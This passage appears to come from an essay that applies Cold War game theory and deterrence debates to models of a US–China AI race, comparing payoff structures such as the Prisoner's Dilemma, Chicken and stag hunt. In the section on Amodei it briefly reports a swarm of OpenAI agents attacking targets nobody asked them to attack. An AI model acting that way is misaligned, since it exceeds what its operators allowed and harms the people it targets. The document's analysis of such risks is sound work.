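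Blackett also noticed that some strategists used a double standard. They said the West must plan for whatever the Soviet Union was capable of doing, but they expected Soviet planners to rely on the West's good intentions. In a passage that Zuckerman quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1985, Blackett dismissed as absurd the idea that an enemy would base his policy on "our own estimate of our moral character". This criticism is valid against anyone who wanted an American first-strike force and expected Moscow to stay calm about it, but it does not apply to Schelling, who had warned that such a force could provoke an attack.

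Blackett's confidence in the balance was an untested assumption, and Wohlstetter had already listed him among the eminent people who took deterrence for granted. The Berlin crisis of 1961 gave each of them some support. The Soviet missile force was so small that Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, drew up a plan to destroy it in a surprise attack. A nuclear force could therefore be as vulnerable as Wohlstetter had said. But Kaysen also estimated that between five and thirteen million Americans might die and that the few surviving Soviet weapons could wipe out New York and Chicago, and the administration rejected the plan.

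Zuckerman had trained in medicine and studied apes before he advised Allied commanders on bombing. By 1961 he was chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence. The New York Times article *U.S. defense trends bring warning* (January 1962) reported his fear that "the new school of theoretical military analysis" and "unwisely used operational analysis" could lead to disaster. His Foreign Affairs article *Judgment and control in modern warfare* (1962) discussed the limits of control. He later recalled that his wartime commanders did not want his opinion until he had learned what happened in actual operations.

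By that standard, nobody was an expert on nuclear war. When a general questioned the qualifications of Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst, Enthoven replied that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general. Governments still had to decide where to put their bombers and needed advice on it.

Wohlstetter answered Blackett in "Sin and Games in America" in 1964, and Zuckerman in The New York Review of Books in 1985. His main evidence was a RAND study he led between 1951 and 1953, in which, he wrote, game theory "played no role at all". The Air Force wanted to know how to base its bombers for the rest of the decade. Most would be B-47 jets, about 1,500 in all, with a combat radius of 2,100 nautical miles. Their targets lay between 3,000 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases, so they would need tanker aircraft, overseas bases or both. The team worked out how each arrangement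 would affect the cost of extending the bombers' range, the supply of bases, losses to enemy fighters and losses on the ground. Officers throughout the Air Force examined the results, and the bomber command adopted the main recommendation in October 1953. Wohlstetter put the saving at some $9 billion.

Zuckerman admitted that he had never heard of the study until he read the book he was reviewing. It was top secret until 1962, so Blackett could not have read it when he wrote his article. Both men had dismissed the strategists without seeing some of their best work. The study also counts against Green's criticism, because Wohlstetter's team began with no theory about the bombers' vulnerability and rejected aircraft shelters, an obvious form of protection, for the bomber threat of the 1950s. Unlike Kahn's team, they also calculated how the different effects would combine.

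But this defence covers only what engineers could measure, and they could not measure Soviet leaders' willingness to take risks. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), Wohlstetter wrote that work of this kind dealt with power relations among states in "a particularly operational and concrete way". That fairly describes the study of bases, but not a theory of Soviet decisions.

### Morgenstern and the poker table

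Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with von Neumann, was both a strategist and a critic of strategists. In *The Question of National Defense* he compared military planning to poker and wrote that game theory had produced rules "directly applicable" to military problems. Green quoted this as an example of borrowed authority. Unlike a nuclear crisis, poker has fixed rules, chips whose value every player knows, and winnings that come from other players' losses.

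Morgenstern's own main lesson contradicts the comparison with poker. He argued that the United States and Russia would each benefit if the other had a retaliatory force that could survive an attack. This is impossible in two-handed poker, which is a zero-sum game. The lesson was sound, but it requires a mixed-motive game.

Zagare reports that Morgenstern, reviewing *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1961, found Schelling's prescriptions "dangerous should they have an influence on policy". One was to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, which works only if the opponent notices the commitment, understands it and still has time to stop. A president in a crisis can't count on these conditions, which the rules guarantee in poker. According to Zagare, statistical comparisons of many confrontations have since cast doubt on these bargaining tactics.

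The American bombing of North Vietnam suggests that Morgenstern had reason to worry. In 1964 John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's at the Pentagon, drew on Schelling's ideas to plan a campaign of gradually increasing pressure. Field describes a meeting at which the two men could not work out what they wanted North Vietnam to stop doing, how bombing would make it stop, or how they would know that the bombing had worked. Schelling advised bombing for no more than three weeks, but it went on for more than three years and, if anything, hardened North Vietnam's will. Schelling was not responsible for how long it lasted, but the tactic depended on Hanoi's payoffs, which neither he nor McNaughton knew.

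### Later theory and credible threats

The best general defence of formal models is that everyone who predicts what an enemy will do has a model, and a written one is easier to criticize. When Blackett said that no rational statesman would attack, he was making assumptions about how likely retaliation was and how much it would hurt, but he didn't give figures for either.

Later theorists also dropped some of the assumptions that Green had attacked. He had called game theory static, and in its simple tables each player does choose only once. Deterrence depends on a later choice, when the victim of an attack has to decide whether to carry out its threat. Schelling answered doubts about such threats by arguing that a leader can benefit from seeming less than fully rational. Zagare objects that this treats leaders as rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring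 others, and that an analyst who can switch between the two assumptions can explain any behaviour.

In Zagare's own model, each country first chooses to wait or attack. The model then adds one move: if only one country attacks, the other can retaliate or give in. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. The next table shows what follows if A attacks while B waits, using the rankings for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with A's payoff first.

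| After A attacks | Prisoner's Dilemma ranking | Chicken ranking |
|---|---|---|
| B retaliates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| B gives in | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| B's better choice | Retaliate | Give in |
| A's result from attacking | 2 | 4 |

With the first ranking, B prefers fighting to losing. A can infer this, so it expects 2 from attacking and 3 from waiting, and it waits. Peace is then a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which neither side relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. Both sides attacking at once is another such equilibrium, but it gives each only 2. With the second ranking, B would give in, so A attacks.

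Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour also solved a version with incomplete information, in which neither side knows whether the other would retaliate. If the ranks stand for real quantities, A should wait when it thinks the chance of retaliation is better than one in two. If A values war at −100 instead of 2, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough to deter it. Kaysen's plan presented Kennedy with a choice of roughly this kind. So a rational government can be deterred without being certain that the other side would retaliate, which answers the complaint that deterrence requires perfect knowledge.

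The model still conveniently treats war as worth the same to a country whether it strikes first or second. If the first strike destroyed most of the victim's weapons, waiting would be much more dangerous. Wohlstetter's bomber studies were meant to solve this problem.

The result also depends on whether a devastated country would prefer retaliation to surrender. Field doubts that a leader who cared only about his own side's welfare would see value in killing millions of Soviet citizens after American cities lay in ruins. Zagare replies that a leader who prefers retaliation is rational by definition, since rationality means pursuing one's preferences effectively, whatever those preferences are. Neither can point to a leader who has faced the choice. Zagare also allows that neither superpower may have wanted to upset the status quo, in which case there was no attack for deterrence to prevent.

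### How much game theory guided policy

Field argues that most of Schelling's advice came from introspection, casual observation and common sense, and not, as his reputation suggests, from deductions in game theory. Field also finds few traces of Schelling's influence on the nuclear policy of the 1950s. Schelling had written that part of the study of mixed-motive games "is necessarily empirical", because nobody can deduce what players will expect of each other. In September 1961 he ran war games at Camp David for officials and strategists, including Kaysen and Henry Kissinger. However hard he provoked them, neither team would use nuclear weapons. Field thinks that Schelling and Rapoport largely agreed about the limits of formal theory, despite Schelling's angry review of Rapoport's book. In a new preface to his own book, Schelling (1980) wrote that he had been mistaken to hope that game theory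 might turn towards practical applications.

The historian S. M. Amadae gives game theory a larger and more harmful role. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, argues that it favoured preparing to fight a nuclear war over mutual assured destruction, in which each side relies on being able to destroy the other after an attack. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would exploit even a peaceful opponent. Threatening revenge that would gain nothing does not deter such an opponent, so a strategist looks for a threat that would be worth carrying out, which requires the ability to prevail at every level of a war. Amadae's main example is Jimmy Carter, who took office hoping to reduce nuclear weapons but in 1980 signed Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to being able to fight a prolonged nuclear war.

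Amadae shows that the theory fitted the policy, but it is less clear that the theory produced the policy. She traces Carter's change of mind to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, and elsewhere notes that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s. The logical link between the theory and the policy is also weaker than she suggests, since in Zagare's model two countries with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences can deter each other by waiting and being ready to retaliate.

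Field, Amadae and Zagare use the same mathematics but make different assumptions about what leaders want and what moves they have. Field derives a case for striking first, Amadae a case for preparing to fight, and Zagare a case for waiting. This supports Green's complaint that a calculation cannot validate the policy its author has built into it. But readers can see exactly where the three disagree only because they state their assumptions.

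Zagare gives the present relationship between the United States and China as an example of a game. But game theorists use the word so broadly that an analyst who calls a rivalry a game has hardly begun to describe it. Anyone who reads a model of a later rivalry, including one over AI, can check whether its conclusion depends on these assumptions:

1. Each country acts as a single player with one set of goals.
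2. The analyst knows how each player ranks the outcomes and, where the argument needs it, by how much.
3. The players calculate correctly from accurate information.
4. The players, their possible moves and the rules stay the same.
5. Both sides understand a signal or a limit in the same way.
6. Each side would carry out its threats when the time came.
7. Moving second costs little.
8. Several dangers together are no worse than each of them alone.
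9. The other side will trust intentions that one's own side would never take on trust.

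## Which game the AI race models describe

An analyst modeling an AI race must assign values to winning, losing and disaster. People who want the United States to race have discussed all three at length, and several models based on their premises lead to conclusions against racing.

### The case for racing

Supporters of a race are usually thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made their case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31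 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make decades of military progress in a few years, so he thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

The lead might also last, because AI systems can help to build better ones. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave this as a reason to keep advanced chips from China in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips. If China could get them, both countries would have such systems, and China could probably direct more of its talent and money to military uses. Aschenbrenner adds that losing to a dictatorship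 would be worse than an ordinary defeat. A ruler whose police and soldiers were obedient robots would not have to fear a coup or a revolt, so his rule might never end.

Aschenbrenner calls the obvious alternative, a treaty, "fanciful". He argues that the arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. An agreement to have none would have been less stable, because the first to cheat would have gained an enormous advantage. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness, because a secret crash programme could win complete dominance within months.

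Supporters also argue that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead of its rival could spend six months checking whether it still controls its systems, but a country two months ahead would risk falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, arguing that in a closer contest companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Asked in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview how he could support export controls after warning about races, Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed".

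Amodei has since become more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he still rejected a complete pause and wanted to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. Someone can therefore want the United States to stay ahead without wanting it to go as fast as possible. This position is missing from most of the simple models, in which a government can only race or hold back.

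### A lead that pays for caution

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, which supports part of this case. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

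Suppose two teams know that one is ahead by d. If the leader takes care s, the other team can win only by taking less care than s − d, for a payoff just below s − d. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It will accept defeat if s − d is no more than s(1 − e), or equivalently if s is no more than d/e. So d/e is the most care the leader can take without giving the other team a reason to try to win. With total enmity (e = 1), the chance of a safe result is only 20 per cent if the lead is 0.2, and zero if there is no lead.

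So a larger lead does make a safe result more likely in this model, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei say, but so does less enmity. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of a safe result rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the same increase that doubling the lead would produce. The formula can therefore support a case for diplomacy as well as one for export controls.

The payoffs strangely assume that, under total enmity, a team that loses to a safe winner gets 0, the same as in a disaster. The model therefore can't represent a government that hates its rival but would still rather lose than see humanity destroyed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat, so a government could choose to stop racing purely out of self-interest.

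### Trust instead of temptation

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the main premises of the case for racing but drew the opposite conclusion. They assumed that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, could not see how far the project had progressed, or expected to win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Hiding a project of that size would be very hard. And if China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

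Katzke and Futerman found two more dangers in the same premises. If people lost control of a system that could defeat every army, it would also threaten the country that built it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that both governments would prefer no race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, shared restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p. A government should therefore hold back if p is greater than one in nine. With payoffs like these, they say, even poor inspections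 would provide enough assurance.

The result depends heavily on the 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman's own premise is that being at a rival's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state, yet the 0 makes it only slightly worse than a race. If holding back alone were worth −100, a government would need to be 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might end almost as badly. If racing together were then worth −90, the government would need to be only 56 per cent sure. All three versions are stag hunts, but a government that is 75 per cent sure would do better to race in the second version and to hold back in the other two.

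Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that not building it carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which would be just as bad. A government that wants to survive chooses the smaller risk and builds. An agreement would change this decision if it reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent, even if some chance remained.

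The dispute then depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a project would need vast new data centres that satellites can see. Inspectors must also see enough to be sure that the other side is complying, without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat any treaty on military AI in general, since the same systems have civilian uses everywhere, but not a treaty limited to superintelligence. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with far fewer chips. Aschenbrenner's objection would still apply if inspectors detected a secret project a few months late.

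In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, the philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) also arrived at the stag hunt, but with a different argument. They said that people usually race for something that only one of them can have and that neither can keep from the other. AI differs in both respects. A company can refuse to serve foreign users, as OpenAI did with users in China. One person's use of a model doesn't prevent another's, and anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. They concluded that the two countries could gain more by cooperating on trade and on preventing dangerous mistakes.

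This describes software well, but it doesn't show that the race is a stag hunt. Aschenbrenner worries about military superiority, which two countries can't share the way a million people can share a model. Even if cooperation brings large gains, a government may gain still more by exploiting a rival that cooperates, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Babic and Wong give no payoffs, so a reader can't tell whether they have ruled this out.

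### One race, five games

A single example can produce all of these games. It comes from none of the papers above, and its numbers are only illustrative. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. Winning is worth 10, losing −4 and shared restraint 6 to each. A disaster is worth −100 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a disaster a race is worth 3 on average. The risk of disaster is r1 if one state races and r2 if both do. The expected payoffs are:

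- racing alone: 10(1 − r1) − 100r1 = 10 − 110r1
- holding back alone: −4(1 − r1) − 100r1 = −4 − 96r1
- racing together: 3(1 − r2) − 100r2 = 3 − 103r2

| Risk if one races, if both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 6 | 8.9 | 0.94 | −4.96 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2%, 10% | 6 | 7.8 | −7.3 | −5.92 | Chicken |
| 5%, 10% | 6 | 4.5 | −7.3 | −8.8 | Stag hunt |
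| 1%, 2% | 0.5 | 8.9 | 0.94 | −4.96 | Deadlock |
| 0%, 0% | 3 | 10 | 3 | −4 | Constant-sum |

At 2 and 10 per cent, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken, because racing each other is now worse than losing. At 5 and 10 per cent, racing alone is also worse than shared restraint, and a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The deadlock has the same risks as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the states get so little from shared restraint that they would rather race. The last row is the only one in which the two states' payoffs add up to the same total, 6, in every outcome. This requires that racing carry no risk of disaster and that restraint bring no benefit beyond the average result of racing.

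Small changes in the risks can change the game. Racing against a state that holds back is the better choice only if r1 is below 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent. Suppose two analysts agree that r2 is 8 per cent, but one thinks r1 is 3 per cent and the other 4. The first is describing a Prisoner's Dilemma and will advise racing whatever the rival does. The second is describing a stag hunt and will advise finding out what the rival intends. Rapoport's complaint about probabilities applies to both, because no one can tell 3 per cent from 4 for a technology that does not yet exist.

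The value assigned to disaster matters just as much. If the risks are 1 and 2 per cent, changing that value from −100 to −1,000 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma. An analyst who pictures disaster as a very bad war may therefore advise racing, while one who pictures human extinction advises stopping, even though they agree on every probability.

The two governments may also disagree about the risks. Suppose Washington believes they are 1 and 2 per cent and Beijing believes they are 5 and 10. Washington will race regardless. Beijing would have held back if it could trust Washington to do the same, but it knows Washington will race, so it races too. One government's optimism is enough to make both race. Mistaken beliefs about the rival can have the same effect. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington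 seems so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right and the game is a stag hunt, the United States could be racing against a country that would have been willing to hold back.

Amodei objects to figures like these for a different reason. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of the example, which takes r1 and r2 as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman avoided the problem by letting each team choose its level of care. But the teams in their model chose less care when the race was close, so people who can control the risk won't necessarily keep it low.

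### Unequal rivals and repeated choices

Roussel and colleagues made a more general map of this kind for two states of unequal strength, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do enough harm, both pause. If the harm would be small enough compared with that of losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In some intermediate cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. In others, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

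The last result is a problem for people who say that a lead makes AI development safer. The leader may use its lead for safety research, as they hope, while the danger comes from a desperate rival that cuts corners to catch up. Supporters of export controls can answer that a rival without enough chips will not catch up no matter how many corners it cuts. Roussel and colleagues also found that both sides have more reason to pause when they are moderately unsure what building superintelligence would require, because neither can then count on winning.

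Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15 per cent largely on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. If r1 and r2 are both 15 per cent in the example above, the game is a stag hunt, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that its rival will. The survey is evidence of what experts fear, which may well influence governments, but it does not measure the risk itself, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about that risk. They also concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, though they think rising concern about AI is widening them.

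In their model each state chooses once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change their speed at any time, from a complete stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster is possible only when at least one company's AI is ahead of safety research. It can then happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

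The companies have a reason to take this risk, because their profits grow when they advance together. Profits grow at a rate m if both go at full speed, and at gm if both keep pace with safety research, where g is the speed of that research as a fraction of full speed. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)m to their growth rate. If the risk of disaster is constant, both companies prefer the slower pace only when the risk is greater than this. For example, if m is 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, racing is better for both companies unless the yearly risk of disaster is above 5 per cent. Below that level they are in something like a deadlock, and helping them to trust each other would achieve nothing.

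In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do, much as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing could still be an equilibrium even if safety research moved almost as fast as AI development. The model assumes that companies care only about their own profits, so any concern for the public would make pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

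They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking away. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to support the opposite conclusion, since Roussel and colleagues report that in its model, knowing too much about a rival's progress encourages teams to neglect safety. The results differ because each team in that older model chooses its level of care only once, so a team that learns it is level with its rival can use the news only to cut corners. In the newer model, a company that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows this in advance. Governments therefore have a case for openness if they can respond to each other, but the older model is the better guide if the first real breakthrough would decide the race.

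### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to make governments hold back without trusting each other. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival tried to use it to dominate, and this threat would deter the rival from trying. This resembles nuclear deterrence, except that the threatened state would act before the weapon exists.

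Suppose that in the example's Prisoner's Dilemma, with risks of 1 and 2 per cent, a state that has held back gets one more move. If its rival races, the state can accept defeat, which is worth −4.96, or sabotage the rival's project, which leaves each side with, say, −2. It prefers sabotage, so the rival can now expect −2 from racing alone instead of 8.9 and is better off with shared restraint, worth 6. Zagare's model of nuclear deterrence works the same way.

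But sabotage might start a war. If war is worth −100 to each side, the threatened state will prefer sabotage to defeat only if it thinks the chance of war is below about 3 per cent, and above that its threat is a bluff. It must also discover the project in time, and its sabotage must work. A government losing a race might want to attack for the same reasons even if nobody had proposed a system of deterrence. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives for first strikes could be "tremendous" while there is still time to disable the other side's computers. The proposal therefore depends on a small probability of war that no one can measure, much as the Cold War strategists' threats did.

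### Who is playing, and for what

In all of the two-state models, each government builds the AI itself, which is one of the assumptions that critics of the nuclear strategists had attacked. In the United States and China, companies build it. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. The American government can't choose to hold back unless it can also restrain its companies. If the companies keep racing one another, a Chinese promise of restraint will not remove the risk of disaster, so shared restraint will be worth less to Washington than it is in the models. For this reason, Amodei's plan includes an agreement among companies in democratic countries, though he notes that some forms of it would be legally difficult without government help.

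Companies may also have different preferences from their governments. A Fudan University paper on Anthropic describes a pause that the company proposed on condition that leading laboratories in several countries also stopped and that everyone could verify it. If the offer is sincere, Anthropic either has the preferences of a player in a Stag Hunt or expects others to punish it later for cheating, so it is not in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. But Anthropic gives up nothing until the others accept, and its offer doesn't show what Washington or Beijing would do.

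Most of the tables also give the two sides the same payoffs. Restraint is worth 6 to each, as though both would stop at the same point. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If a freeze that preserved the American lead were worth 6 to Washington but only 0.5 to Beijing, with risks of 1 and 2 per cent, Washington would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma and Beijing in a deadlock, where it would rather race than accept the freeze, however good the inspections were.

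This is a problem for anyone who wants to gain a lead before negotiating. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He thinks China would accept because it would have no better choice. Salib would have the United States threaten to restrict trade to obtain a mutual deal. Both want to make refusal worse for China, but a government that expects to lose everything may find sabotage more attractive than either offer.

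There may also be nothing to win. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI development has no finish line. Knowledge spreads quickly, too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released a similar model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival. They admit that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy than software.

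Supporters of an American lead can accept much of this. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. Its argument for export controls depends on chips, which are hard to copy. The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that self-improving AI could widen a small lead faster than knowledge leaks out. They doubt this would last long, because hardware and electricity would become the limits, and China is very good at building power stations. By September 2026, Amodei believed that self-improvement had begun to speed up progress across the industry, which makes the question more urgent but doesn't show how long a lead would last.

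How long a lead lasts can change the game even if the risk of disaster stays the same. Suppose that leads are brief, so winning is worth 6 instead of 10 and losing is worth 0 instead of −4. If that risk is 1 per cent when one state races and 2 per cent when both do, racing alone is now worth 4.94, less than the 6 from shared restraint, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is better than about two in three. Roussel and colleagues also found that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

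### Racing without a zero-sum belief

One rivalry can also contain several games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, treats a race for capabilities as a Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. Someone who talks about "the AI race" as a single contest may overlook that two governments could be deadlocked over advanced chips and still both want to prevent an accident with a dangerous model.

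The charge of zero-sum thinking doesn't apply to most of the formal models. The models by Katzke and Futerman, Roussel and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) all include a disaster that both sides want to avoid. Nor does the charge apply to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a narrow victory could bring the world close to self-destruction. He and his critics disagree about how likely disaster is, how long a lead would last and whether anyone could enforce a treaty. The charge better fits a politician who talks only of winning, although even he may have judged that the risk of disaster is small.

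A government can also race without believing that AI is a zero-sum game. With risks of 1 and 2 per cent, it can see that a race gives each side 0.94 when both could have had 6, and still race. It already knows that the game is not zero-sum, so telling it this would not help. It needs a reason to expect that cheating would fail, and inspection might provide one, as in Rapoport's test ban game. Here cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have more than about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it in time for the other side to catch up. Aschenbrenner's strongest point is about timing. If a few months' lead would be decisive, an inspector who always found the secret project, but found it six months late, would not deter anyone.

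## What experiments show about rivalry, trust and labels

Two rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, so cooperation may benefit both even without inspectors. Anatol Rapoport and his colleague Albert Chammah tested whether people would discover this for themselves, in experiments that Kopelman dates to between 1962 and 1964.

### Three hundred plays

Rapoport and Chammah had pairs of students play the Prisoner's Dilemma 300 times for money, without talking to each other. Players who both cooperated won money from the experimenters, but players who both defected lost their own. Cooperation fell at first, as players discovered the temptation to defect, and then slowly recovered. By the end, more than half of the pairs of men had "locked in" on cooperation, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Women cooperated less, and the reviewer could not explain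 why.

The experimenters also varied the payoffs. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation R, for mutual defection P, for defecting alone T and for cooperating alone S. O'Grady (1970), in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reports that one ratio best described how much people cooperated:

(R − P) / (T − S)

People cooperated more when the gain from mutual cooperation was larger relative to the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. This ratio is 0.5 in Rapoport's test ban game and about 0.37 in the AI race example with disaster risks of 1 and 2 per cent, so by this measure cooperation is harder in the AI race example.

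Some players kept cooperating while their partners kept defecting. Rapoport called these players martyrs, and they failed to win their partners over about two and a half times as often as they succeeded. The reviewer noticed that some of the partners had just begun to cooperate when the martyr lost patience. Even so, a government hoping to set an example by disarming alone could take little comfort from these odds.

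*Experiments with Social Traps IV* (Rapoport, Diekmann and Franzen, 1995) gave two explanations for why pairs became locked into cooperation or defection. Pairs keep cooperating because each player has learned that the other will retaliate against a defection, and they keep defecting because whoever makes the first peace offer will probably lose by it. The paper calls the first of these a deterrence effect, which is striking because Rapoport had spent years attacking the theorists of deterrence. In the paper's own experiment, players met different members of a group in turn. Strong lock-in appeared when players learned how their current partner had treated other people, but not when they had no such information.

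### Tit for tat

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at Michigan, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using computer programs instead of students. He invited game theorists to submit strategies and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

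Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the simplest entry, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's last move. It won with an average of about 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken cooperation would have earned. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with 62 entries. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, but it won again when Rapoport resubmitted it.

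Tit for Tat did well because it never defected first, answered every defection at once, and returned to cooperation as soon as the other program did. Its behaviour was also easy to recognise, and trying to exploit it brought no lasting advantage.

Tit for tat can never beat the program it is playing. Against one that always defects, it loses the first round and draws the other 199, finishing with 199 points to its opponent's 204. It won Axelrod's tournaments because they counted total points rather than matches won. It drew high-scoring matches with programs that were willing to cooperate, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Anyone who recommends tit for tat to a government is therefore assuming that the government cares more about how well it does than about whether it is ahead of its rival.

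The tournament results also depended on which programs people entered. Axelrod found that tit for two tats, a still more patient program that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it. Someone did submit it to the second tournament, where it came twenty-fourth because some of the new programs exploited its patience.

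Simpson recounts that Rapoport hoped governments could use tit for tat too. But governments sometimes fail to carry out a move as intended or misread the other side's move, and the programs in these tournaments never did either.

### One mistaken move

Suppose two players both use tit for tat, and in the third round A defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
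| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

In round 4, B punishes A for the mistake, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5, A punishes B for the punishment. They continue like this until one of them makes another mistake, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next mistake may restore cooperation, if the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by accident. It may equally leave both players defecting, for 1 point each. If mistakes keep happening at random, the players will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they tossed coins to choose their moves. This is true however rare the mistakes are, but rarer mistakes mean it takes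 longer.

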